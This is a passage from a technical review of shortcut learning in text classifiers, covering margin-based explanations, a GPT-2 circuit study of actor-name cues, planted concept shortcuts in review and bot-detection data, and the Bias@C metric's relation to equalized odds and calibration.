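In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) produced this result with 1,000 artificial examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label, +1 or −1, so a linear classifier could have labelled every example correctly from that number alone. Another, the shortcut, was +10 or −10, and its sign matched the label in 90% of the examples. The other 298 were random noise. The trained classifier was right on all the training examples, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut's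 sign matched the label only 10% of the time.

Puli and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the classifier's score for an example multiplied by the true label. A large positive margin means a confident correct answer, and log loss keeps falling as margins grow. When several linear classifiers fit the training data perfectly, gradient training tends towards the one that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. The shortcut's values are ten times as large as those of the perfect feature, which equals the label, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 examples, but the classifier can memorise these individually using the 298 noise values in each example. They prove that the trained classifier will depend more on the shortcut than on the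 perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough, the noise values numerous enough and the shortcut's scale large enough.

If this explanation is right, a loss function that discourages very large margins should weaken the shortcut. Puli and colleagues tried four such functions on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label "toxic". Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and identity that the classifier handles worst, rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 69.9%.

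The margin is probably not the whole explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, such as pictures of waterbirds in front of water. They use squared error instead of log loss. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the trained network's weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

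$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{v + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. With $m_k = 1$ and $v = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With very little scatter, $v = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The network therefore favours the features of large clusters because examples vary within each cluster, and it also learns those features faster. Lim and colleagues found that the preference can persist when the loss penalises large margins. Their experiments used images, so for text this is only a plausible second cause.

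Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so less often, then made the shortcut more available by enlarging its values. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Networks with more layers relied on it more.

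Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. They probably showed little because Hermann and colleagues added no noise values that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers, the type of network used in BERT and the GPT models, with simpler feed-forward networks. Each feature in the data was a string of bits, and its value depended on whether a hidden selection of those bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings made a feature harder to learn. In one experiment, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one harder feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the perfect feature once its string reached ten bits. With unlimited fresh examples,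 the feed-forward networks improved but the transformers often did worse. In a review, food is an easy feature to learn, while irony is hard because it depends on a combination of many words. But bit strings are very different from language, and the transformers tested were small.

### From separate words to a concept

A classifier trained on data where "burgers" and "salsa" appear in positive reviews can also respond to "Thai steak". The usual explanation is that a language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and that words with related meanings have similar vectors. The output layer multiplies those numbers by weights and adds the results, so similar vectors get similar scores. When training raises the score of "positive" for "burgers", it also raises it for words with similar vectors.

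Zhou, Xu and colleagues looked for such neighbourhoods in a classifier of Amazon shoe reviews, a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). They took three concepts, size, colour and style, and found the words most closely associated with each by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(t, c) = \log\frac{p(t, c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of reviews that contain the word $t$, $p(c)$ the share that contain the concept $c$, and $p(t,c)$ the share that contain both. A word found in 2% of all reviews but in 6% of those about size has a PMI of $\log 3$, or 1.10. The ten words with the highest PMI for size included "small" and "sizing", and those for colour included "teal" and "maroon". The researchers fed these words to the classifier and grouped the resulting last-layer vectors by similarity. Words for the same concept tended to be in the same group.

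This evidence is thin because it rests on fewer than 30 words, which the classifier received one at a time instead of in reviews. Zhou, Xu and colleagues say that each cluster represents a concept, but they report four clusters for three concepts and do not explain the fourth. They also did not test whether the clustering causes the shortcut, for example by checking whether more tightly clustered concepts produce stronger shortcuts.

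Zhou, Tang and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar countries and cities is better evidence that classifiers generalise in this way, because it measures predictions. Reversing the pattern lowered BERT's accuracy by 26.9 points with these unfamiliar names, and by 27.0 points when the cue was the single word "honestly", which appeared thousands of times in training and again in the test.

### An actor's name inside GPT-2

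Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, followed a shortcut through the layers of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They took 24,862 short extracts from film reviews and replaced the original names in a few positive ones with the name of a "Good" actor, and in a few negative ones with the name of a "Bad" actor. These two actors appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. They then trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment and tested it on about 10,000 reviews, using the original name, the Good actor's name and the Bad actor's name in turn.

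| True sentiment | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

After about 70 training examples, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. This fits the log-odds formula, in which a rare cue that always goes with one label has a very large $\lambda$. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Accuracy on misleading reviews fell by 4 points even when names appeared in just 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those had the expected label.

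Each layer of GPT-2 has attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position separately. To find which components carried the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the Bad actor, then with that name replaced by a random one of the same length and gender. They then ran the original review again, replacing one component's output with its output for the random name, and measured how far the balance between the two labels moved. A large shift meant that the component carried the effect of the name.

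Three attention heads in late layers (10 and 11) had the largest direct effect on the label. The MLPs had almost no direct effect, but they affected the label indirectly by changing the input to those heads, and the first-layer MLP mattered most. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that early MLPs add information about the actor at the position of the name, and that the late heads, which they call Label Heads, carry it to the end of the prompt, where it pushes the prediction towards a label. In GPT-2, information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so what the heads take from the name's position cannot reflect the sentences after it. In this respect, the push resembles the constant $\lambda(s)$, which is added regardless of the other content.

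Eshuijs and colleagues tested this account with two interventions. In the first, they gave the model positive reviews with a random name but inserted the activity that the Bad actor produces along this pathway. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, which is 57% of the fall that the Bad actor causes. In negative reviews, where the Bad actor raises accuracy, the same intervention reproduced 69% of the rise. In the second intervention, they switched off the Label Heads. A misleading name then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. The Good actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points, so the heads do not account for the whole shortcut.

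An actor's name is a simpler cue than a concept such as food, and Eshuijs and colleagues say that the model may process other kinds of shortcut along a different path.

### Beer reviews with planted concepts

Zhou, Tang and colleagues planted two concept shortcuts in reviews that rate a beer's palate, meaning its taste and feel in the mouth, on a four-step scale from 0.4 to 1.0. In one version, they added a remark about the aroma or appearance of some beer to every palate review. The share of remarks about aroma rose with the palate rating, from none at the lowest rating to a third, two thirds and then all at the highest. They chose remarks without regard to whether these were favourable, so a remark could help predict the rating only through its topic. In the other version, they paired every palate review with an aroma review of the same rating, so a classifier could predict the palate rating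 from praise or criticism of the aroma.

The classifiers were BERT and three of Meta's Llama models, all trained on these texts. The table gives each classifier's macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for the individual ratings. The F1 score for a rating combines the share of texts with that rating that the classifier finds and how often it is right when it assigns that rating. In the reversed tests, either aroma remarks appeared with low palate ratings, or the aroma ratings no longer matched the palate ratings.

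| Model | Topic cue, usual test | Topic cue, reversed | Aroma rating cue, usual test | Aroma rating cue, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.786 | 0.658 | 0.905 | 0.694 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.797 | 0.772 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.441 |

The topic cue, which is the purer test of a concept shortcut, lowered BERT's score by 0.128 and the Llama models' scores by 0.02 or less. The aroma rating cue was stronger, which is not surprising because it is a second opinion about the same beer, expressed in the same vocabulary as the first. The shortcut probably explains part of BERT's high score on the usual test with this cue.

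### Topic and emotion in bot detection

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, tested similar cues in classifiers that decide from an account's posts whether a person or a program runs it. They selected accounts, without adding to or editing the posts, so that some property of the writing matched the label in every training example. To tie emotion to the label, for instance, they might train on bots with happy posts and humans with angry posts, then test on the reverse. For topic, they separated posts about daily life from posts about pop culture and sports. The classifier was a small network on top of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with RoBERTa's parameters kept fixed.

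The table shows accuracy on the reversed test sets of three standard collections, after training on balanced data and on data with the shortcut.

| Collection | Topic, balanced | Topic, shortcut | Emotion, balanced | Emotion, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 98.5% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 84.9% |
| Cresci-2017 | 89.4% | 58.7% | 96.3% | 55.5% |
| Twibot-20 | 66.3% | 16.4% | 68.4% | 11.0% |

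A shortcut does much more damage when the bots are hard to recognise. In Cresci-2015, where a classifier trained on balanced data is almost always right, the topic shortcut lowered the score by 4.4 points. In Twibot-20, where the posts give much weaker evidence, the classifier relied almost entirely on topic or emotion. On test accounts where topic or emotion had no relation to the label, it scored only 53.5% and 52.0%, respectively.

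When the correlation between emotion and the label has no exceptions, $\lambda$ is infinite, and nothing in the training data penalises a classifier that uses only emotion. The Cresci-2015 classifier still relied mostly on something else, as one would expect if the availability of the features determines which ones a classifier uses.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Except for the Llama models, the classifiers in the last two experiments are discriminative, which means they estimate the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier estimates how probable the text would be under each label, multiplies this by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest result. A perfect generative classifier would apply Bayes' rule to the same probabilities and arrive at the same log-odds $\lambda(s)$ as a perfect discriminative one, so any advantage in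 avoiding shortcuts has to come from the way imperfect models learn. This is a reason to doubt that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts in general, although several researchers hope they do and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) says so in its title.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, point out that most of the evidence for the hope that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts comes from images. They began with artificial data in which a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time, and trained a discriminative and a generative network of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters). The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every training-set size. But its overall accuracy was also lower, and fell to near chance when they added irrelevant noise, so some of the gap may reflect a poor model of the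 data rather than reliance on the shortcut.

A text experiment on a style shortcut, rather than a concept shortcut, compared BERT with a GPT-2 that was given the label first and then scored the whole text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote film reviews, with most positive ones in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews and was random in the test reviews, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for the generative GPT-2.

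CivilComments comes closer to a natural concept shortcut, because people mention religion, race and gender more often in toxic comments. On this dataset, BERT's worst-group accuracy ranged from 38.1% to 44.8%, depending on model size. The generative GPT-2 scored 0% at the smallest size and between 27.1% and 36.7% at the others. The 0% is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the model's overall scores, which another small model matched exactly, are those of a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic. Such a classifier gets every toxic comment wrong, whatever identities the comment mentions.

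Kasa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with the label after the text, so it predicts the label as the next word. This version reached 52.9% and 54.0% at the two middle sizes, better than BERT, but the one that started from OpenAI's pretrained weights reached only 40.6%. The results seem to depend on whether the model has to account for the whole text to classify it. These comparisons between BERT and GPT-2 are less controlled than the one with artificial data, because the two models differ in design and pretraining, and Kasa and colleagues ran each with a single random seed.

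### Larger and newer models

Larger models are not always more robust to shortcuts. In the beer reviews, Llama 2 13B lost more performance than the 7B version when the aroma ratings stopped matching, and Llama 3 8B, a newer model with better pretraining, lost the most. The two Llama 2 models differed more when the shortcut was the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews. Macro F1 fell from 0.514 to 0.472 for the 7B version, but from 0.723 to 0.161 for the 13B version. The smaller model was more robust partly because it had learned less from the training data, including the shortcut. Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may also be better at picking up subtle cues. Across all their experiments, though, the Llama models usually lost less than BERT.

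Concept shortcuts also appear in models that can follow instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found them in a fine-tuned Llama 2 and in GPT-3.5 when the examples in the prompt were unbalanced. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews in which a mention of the ambiance always went with a high rating, then tested it with the correlation reversed. Training instructions that described this correlation reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut much more than instructions that named another concept, such as food. This suggests that the model learned a shortcut specific to ambiance.

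*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three common fine-tuning methods on tasks other than classification, namely mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. A spurious cue held in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation, and no method was best throughout.

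The largest commercial models are harder to study because outsiders cannot see or control their training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and that GPT-4o and Llama 4 also do worse when a familiar structure appears in another subject area. The paper calls the results for those two models speculative because outsiders cannot confirm that the correlation was in their training data.

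Public benchmarks raise a further problem, because a model may have been trained on the answers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used a simple classifier to identify test items that a shortcut could solve, and tested open and commercial models on corrupted versions of the benchmarks. It found no link between signs that a model had been trained on a benchmark and its robustness, which counts against memorisation as the main explanation. However, those signs are noisy, and a stronger classifier would have found more items that a shortcut can solve. The experiments with planted concepts avoid both problems, but their largest model has 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

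## Equal average predictions with and without the concept

A simple test for a food shortcut is to compare a classifier's predictions for reviews that mention food with its predictions for reviews that do not. The comparison has to keep the true label fixed. If food reviews are more often favourable than other reviews, even a perfect classifier gives them a higher average probability of "positive". Zhou, Xu and colleagues therefore make the comparison separately for favourable and unfavourable reviews.

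### The criterion and the score

Their criterion is that for every label $l$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(l \mid x) \;:\; c \in a(x),\ y = l\,] = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(l \mid x) \;:\; c \notin a(x),\ y = l\,]$$

where $p(l \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of label $l$ for text $x$, $y$ is the true label, $a(x)$ is the set of concepts that the text contains, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all texts that meet the conditions after the colon. In words: among texts whose true label is $l$, the classifier gives $l$ the same average probability whether or not the text contains concept $c$. The two averages come from different texts. Nobody has to edit a review, so the test needs only a labelled test set and a record of which texts contain the concept.

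For each label, $\Delta_l$ is the left side minus the right side. With two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the score is

$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

Here is an example with invented figures.

| True label | Average probability of the true label, with food | Without food | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.94 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Negative | 0.80 | 0.91 | −0.11 |

Bias@C is 0.04 − (−0.11) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, the unit Zhou, Xu and colleagues use. The classifier does better on positive reviews when they mention food and worse on negative ones, as expected if food pushed it towards "positive". A score above zero means the classifier leans towards "positive" when the concept is present, and a score below zero means it leans towards "negative".

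The score is easier to interpret using the probability of one label, "positive". Among negative reviews, the average probability of "negative" is 0.80 with food, so the average for "positive" is 0.20, compared with 0.09 without food. Bias@C adds this 11-point gap to the 4-point gap among positive reviews, so a score of 15 corresponds to an average gap of 7.5 points.

A score of zero is a weaker condition than the criterion. The criterion requires both $\Delta$s to be zero, but the score is zero whenever they are equal. If food reviews were easier to classify, and the classifier gained 5 points on both labels, it would fail the criterion and still score zero. That seems reasonable for a measure of how much the classifier leans toward one label.

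With more than two labels, Bias@C is the average of $\Delta_i - \Delta_j$ over all pairs in which $i$ is the higher label. For ratings from 0 to 4 there are ten pairs, and collecting the terms gives

$$\text{Bias@C} = \frac{4\Delta_4 + 2\Delta_3 - 2\Delta_1 - 4\Delta_0}{10}$$

The formula leaves out the middle rating, so a shortcut from food to a rating of 2 would not affect the score if it damaged the high and low ratings equally. The formula also assumes that the labels have an order. News topics have no natural order, so the score would depend on how the labels were numbered.

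Zhou, Xu and colleagues also describe $\Delta$ as a difference in accuracy, which it is when the classifier outputs only labels. The two versions can give different results. If food raises a prediction from 0.83 to 0.99, the average probability changes but the accuracy does not.

### Results on five datasets

The study appeared at the ACL conference in 2024, and its models are now old. It covers five public datasets, four of which consist of reviews. The Yelp business and IMDB film datasets use two labels, and the Amazon shoe and CEBaB restaurant datasets use five. The fifth dataset, BoolQ, has yes/no questions about a passage. The training sets range from 2,393 texts for BoolQ to 70,117 for shoes.

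CEBaB came with human concept labels. For the other datasets, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT list the concepts in each text, then chose frequent ones whose presence should not affect the right answer. ChatGPT then marked which texts contained the chosen concepts in two separate runs, and they kept only the texts on which both runs agreed. To check the labeling, they had ChatGPT label "service" in CEBaB, where it matched the human labels 90.4% of the time. Five human annotators had agreed with one another 92.9% of the time on average. The check covered only one concept, but a 9.6% error rate would probably do limited harm. If the errors fell at random on two groups of equal size, they would shrink the true gap between the groups' average predictions by about a fifth.

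For each concept, Zhou, Xu and colleagues made a biased training set by deleting texts that had both the concept and the less common kind of label. In the biased set for Yelp food, every food review is positive, but other reviews still have both labels. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and Llama 2 7B on the original and biased sets. They instead gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled examples in its prompt. In a biased prompt, the four examples with the concept all had one kind of label and the four without it had the other. In a balanced prompt, the labels were evenly split in both groups.

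The table gives Bias@C for all 14 concepts. For those marked (−), the biased training set kept only texts with negative labels, or "no" for BoolQ.

| Concept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, biased | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, biased | GPT-3.5, balanced | GPT-3.5, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size (−) | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 | 0.95 | −2.64 |
| Shoes: colour | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 | 9.46 | 10.99 |
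| Shoes: style | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 | 11.58 | 12.56 |
| IMDB: acting | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 | 3.58 | 3.99 |
| IMDB: comedy | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 3.70 | 5.64 |
| IMDB: music | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 | 6.40 | 5.45 |
| Yelp: food | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.97 | 1.70 |
| Yelp: service (−) | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Yelp: price | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 | −0.87 | 1.17 |
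| CEBaB: food | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 | 0.66 | 3.24 |
| CEBaB: service | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 | 0.65 | −2.77 |
| CEBaB: ambiance | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 | 2.58 | 2.21 |
| BoolQ: country (−) | −1.22 | −18.90 | −9.72 | −9.67 | −1.80 | −2.90 |
| BoolQ: history | 5.21 | 50.63 | 0.82 | 2.73 | −3.88 | −3.93 |

With DistilBERT, biased training moved the score in the expected direction for 13 of the 14 concepts. The score for CEBaB food went from −0.71 to 14.94. The score for Yelp service, where the biased set kept only negative service reviews, went from 2.44 to −3.85. The exception was music in film reviews, whose score fell from 12.07 to 8.25 although every music review in the biased set was positive. Zhou, Xu and colleagues don't explain this drop. It could be due to chance, because their tables give no error margins and each score depends on its smallest group of texts. In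 a hypothetical test set with only 100 negative music reviews, if the classifier got 85 of them right, that accuracy alone would have a standard error of 3.6 points.

The effect was much smaller in Llama 2, the larger model. Over the 12 review concepts, biased training moved the score in the expected direction by an average of 6.3 points for DistilBERT and 1.8 for Llama 2. Llama 2 was also more accurate on most of these reviews, which would fit the log-odds account of shortcuts, since a concept changes few labels when the opinion is clear. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so size may not fully explain the smaller effect.

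Biased prompts had even weaker effects. For GPT-3.5, the average shift was about 1.2 points, with 9 of the 12 concepts moving in the expected direction. This count is uncertain because the results table lists CEBaB service as the service concept with negative examples, while the paper's text names Yelp service. If the text is correct, the count is 7. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that a few examples are not enough to create a strong shortcut.

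### Why accuracy can hide the lean

Zhou, Xu and colleagues also measured accuracy separately on texts with and without each concept, after balancing the labels in both groups. With biased training, DistilBERT's average accuracy on the review datasets fell from 79.38% to 74.31% for texts with the concept and from 78.08% to 76.56% for the rest. For some concepts, though, the two accuracies were close while Bias@C was large. With the original film reviews, accuracy was 88.93% for those that mention music and 91.55% for the others, but Bias@C was 12.07.

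The reason is arithmetic. When half the texts in each group have each label, the difference in accuracy is the average of the two $\Delta$s:

$$\text{Acc@C} - \text{Acc@NoC} = \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_0}{2}$$

Acc@C is the accuracy with the concept, and Acc@NoC is the accuracy without it. When a classifier leans towards one label, one $\Delta$ rises and the other falls, so the changes largely cancel in the average but add up in Bias@C.

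The most extreme case is "history" in BoolQ. After biased training, DistilBERT answered 55.22% of the questions about history correctly and 57.37% of the others, yet Bias@C was 50.63. If both measures come from the same predictions, solving for the two $\Delta$s shows that DistilBERT was about 23 points more accurate on history questions than on the others when the right answer was "yes", and about 27 points less accurate when it was "no". Even with the original data, DistilBERT got only about 60% right, so it had hardly learned the task and the concept could have a large effect on its answers.

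### Rebalancing the training data

To reduce the lean, Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the training data in three ways. Downsampling deletes texts that have the concept and the more common label until the labels are balanced. Upsampling adds texts with the rarer label. ChatGPT creates them by inserting the concept into reviews that have this label but not the concept, without changing the sentiment. The third method masks associated words, as mentioned earlier.

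They tested these methods with DistilBERT on the eight review concepts whose score was above 1 with the original data. The mean absolute Bias@C fell from 4.90 to 3.43 with downsampling and to 2.74 with the generated reviews. Downsampling often reduced accuracy because it discards data, whereas upsampling raised average accuracy on texts with the concept from 79.24% to 80.38%. Masking lowered the mean only to about 4.4 and increased the absolute bias for two concepts. For shoe colour, it rose from 1.38 to 5.94.

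The results for Llama 2 are less clear. Over ten concepts, the mean absolute score was about 4.2 with the original data, 3.9 with downsampling, 2.9 with generated reviews and 3.0 with masking. Masking words worked nearly as well as generating reviews, which weakens the case against masking. For shoe style, the score was still 13.33 with masking and 11.37 with generated reviews.

### Later uses, including reward models

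Two papers from 2025 apply Bias@C to reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned the Yelp, IMDB and shoe reviews into prompts that ask for a sentiment label, with the correct label as the preferred answer. They made the data concept-biased and trained Llama 3 8B with either an ordinary reward model or one penalized for rewards that vary with the concept.

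With the penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected answers, Bias@C for price in Yelp reviews fell from 18.88 to 0.52, and accuracy on price reviews rose from 71.47% to 99.04%. For music in film reviews, Bias@C also fell, from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy on music reviews dropped from 73.98% to 55.73%, not far above guessing. Another version, with a single penalty for all answers, had a higher Bias@C for music, 9.52, but reached 88.35% accuracy. Choosing between the two by Bias@C alone would therefore favor the much less accurate version for music.

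The drop from 18.88 may also overstate the method's benefit. With the ordinary reward model, Llama 3 classified between 59% and 79% of the Yelp reviews correctly. In Zhou, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the older Llama 2, fine-tuned directly on biased Yelp data, classified at least 97% correctly. The ordinary reward model was therefore a weak baseline, and part of its high score may come from poor training in general.

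Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, compared trained reward models with one that assigns rewards at random. They trained the models on shoe reviews in which positive reviews were about colour and negative ones about size, then varied this correlation in the test data. As they expected, the random model had the lowest Bias@C overall, since it had learned nothing. Its worst accuracy across the test sets was 49%, compared with 31% for an ordinary reward model and 60% for their own method, which tries to separate the concept from the rest of the text. A classifier that always answers "negative" would have a Bias@C of zero. Bias@C is therefore informative only alongside a measure of accuracy, which Ng and colleagues also report.

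*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows the 2024 study's labelling procedure with GPT-4o but replaces its score with accuracy on reviews in which each concept is equally common with both labels. A RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews with unbalanced concepts was 88.50% accurate on similar reviews and 78.83% accurate on balanced ones. This drop could understate the shortcut, because gains and losses can partly cancel on balanced data, or overstate it, because the balanced reviews were about different concepts from the training reviews.

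*Inoculation Prompting* reuses the biased CEBaB design. Its reversed test data avoid this cancellation because a shortcut that favours high ratings for ambiance reviews cannot help when those reviews have low ratings. The paper also repeats the experiment with food as the concept. Unlike the ambiance prompts, the food prompts do not list the concepts in each review, which makes the test closer to ordinary use.

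### A high score without a shortcut

Bias@C can be well above zero for a classifier that pays no attention to the concept. Imagine one that responds only to how strongly a reviewer expresses an opinion. It gives emphatic praise a 0.95 probability of "positive", mild praise 0.70 and any complaint 0.10. Among favourable reviews, 80% of those about food are emphatic, compared with 40% of the others, perhaps because people rave about meals more than about car parks. The average probabilities for favourable reviews are then

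$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90 \quad \text{with food}$$

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.80 \quad \text{without food}$$

All complaints get the same prediction, so $\Delta_0$ is zero and Bias@C is 10. That is higher than 12 of DistilBERT's 14 scores with the original data, although removing the food from any of these reviews would not change the prediction.

Counting correct labels instead of averaging probabilities would give a score of zero in this example, but only because of the particular probabilities chosen. If the classifier gave mild praise 0.45 instead of 0.70, it would mislabel all of it. Accuracy on favourable reviews would be 80% with food and 40% without, for a score of 40.

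Fairness researchers call this difficulty infra-marginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that when two groups have different distributions of risk, a decision rule will usually have different error rates for them, even if it applies the same threshold to everyone. This makes it hard to tell whether a gap in error rates comes from discrimination or from the difference in risk distributions.

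Something like this probably happened with shoe style. DistilBERT scored 11.56 with the original data, and GPT-3.5, which had not been fine-tuned on these reviews, scored 11.58 with balanced prompts. DistilBERT still scored 9.16 after upsampling had balanced the labels of style reviews. Zhou, Xu and colleagues conclude from GPT-3.5's results that language models carry some concept bias of their own. That may be so, but the concept itself is another likely cause, and Bias@C cannot separate the two explanations. The words most closely associated with "style" in their data include "stylish" and "frumpy", which express praise and criticism. A favourable review that calls a shoe stylish is easier to recognise as favourable, whatever the classifier has learned about style as a topic.

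Comparing two models on the same test reviews is safer, because differences in emphasis between the reviews are the same for both. Training on different data could still change how a model responds to emphasis, but this seems unlikely to explain a rise from −0.71 to 14.94 when the training set lost only its negative food reviews. The shifts in the table are therefore good evidence of concept shortcuts, much stronger than the scores for models trained on the original data.

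### A shortcut with a score of zero

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that in the training data, restaurant reviews that mention food tend to be positive and airline reviews that mention food tend to be negative, and that a classifier has learned both patterns. The table gives the classifier's average predicted probability of "positive" on a test set where, for each label, half the reviews that mention food are about restaurants and half are about airlines.

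| True label | Without food | Restaurant, with food | Airline, with food | All food reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Negative | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Food moves every prediction by 10 points, but for each label, the average prediction is the same with and without food. Both $\Delta$s are zero, so the classifier satisfies the criterion itself and not just the weaker condition that Bias@C is zero. The score would be 20 on restaurant reviews alone and −20 on airline reviews alone. An analyst who split the test set by type of business would see the shortcut, but they would first need a reason to split it that way.

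A shortcut can also cancel out the effect of another difference between the texts. If favourable food reviews had an average prediction 10 points lower because they were milder than other favourable reviews, a food shortcut that added 10 points would bring $\Delta_1$ back to zero. Removing the shortcut would then make the classifier's score worse.

### The likeness to equalized odds

Fairness researchers have studied almost the same criterion, with a group of people in place of a concept. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) discusses equalized odds, which requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each prediction, whichever group they belong to. For a classifier that outputs only labels, the equal-average criterion is equalized odds with "mentions food" as the group. Equalized odds is stricter for a classifier that outputs probabilities, because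 it requires the whole distribution of predictions to match, not just the average.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use the version with averages in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their "balance for the positive class" requires the truly positive members of both groups to have the same average score, and "balance for the negative class" requires the same for the truly negative members. With two labels, these conditions together are equivalent to the equal-average criterion.

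Kleinberg and colleagues prove that balance conflicts with calibration within groups, which means that, in each group, 70% of the cases that get a score of 0.70 really are positive, and likewise for every other score. A classifier can satisfy both only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same share of positive cases. The core of the argument is short. Let $\mu$ be the share of positive reviews in a group, $a$ the average probability of "positive" for its positive reviews, and $b$ the average for its negative ones. Calibration makes the group's average prediction equal to $\mu$, so

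$$\mu a + (1-\mu)\,b = \mu, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mu\,(1-a) = (1-\mu)\,b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, as the criterion requires, this equation can hold for two different values of $\mu$ only when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is perfect prediction. For example, suppose half of the reviews without food are positive, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2. The average prediction is then 0.5, which matches the share of positive reviews. If 80% of food reviews are positive and $a$ and $b$ are the same for them, the average prediction is 0.68 instead of 0.8.

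If a concept correlates with the label, the share of positive texts differs between texts with the concept and texts without it, so a classifier that satisfies the criterion must be miscalibrated for at least one of the two groups. This miscalibration is acceptable if the correlation is spurious and likely to change, since probabilities that fit it now would be wrong later. It has no benefit if the correlation is stable and relevant.

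The theorem also applies to a classifier that cannot detect the concept. Suppose it uses only the reviewer's opinion, and its probabilities are accurate for both groups but not always 0 or 1. It must then violate the criterion whenever food reviews are more often positive than other reviews, so the example with emphatic praise is not unusual. A classifier that ignores the concept is guaranteed to satisfy the criterion if, for each label, the features it uses have the same distribution in texts with and without the concept. Matton and colleagues assume this independence in their log-odds formula, but real reviews may be far from satisfying it.

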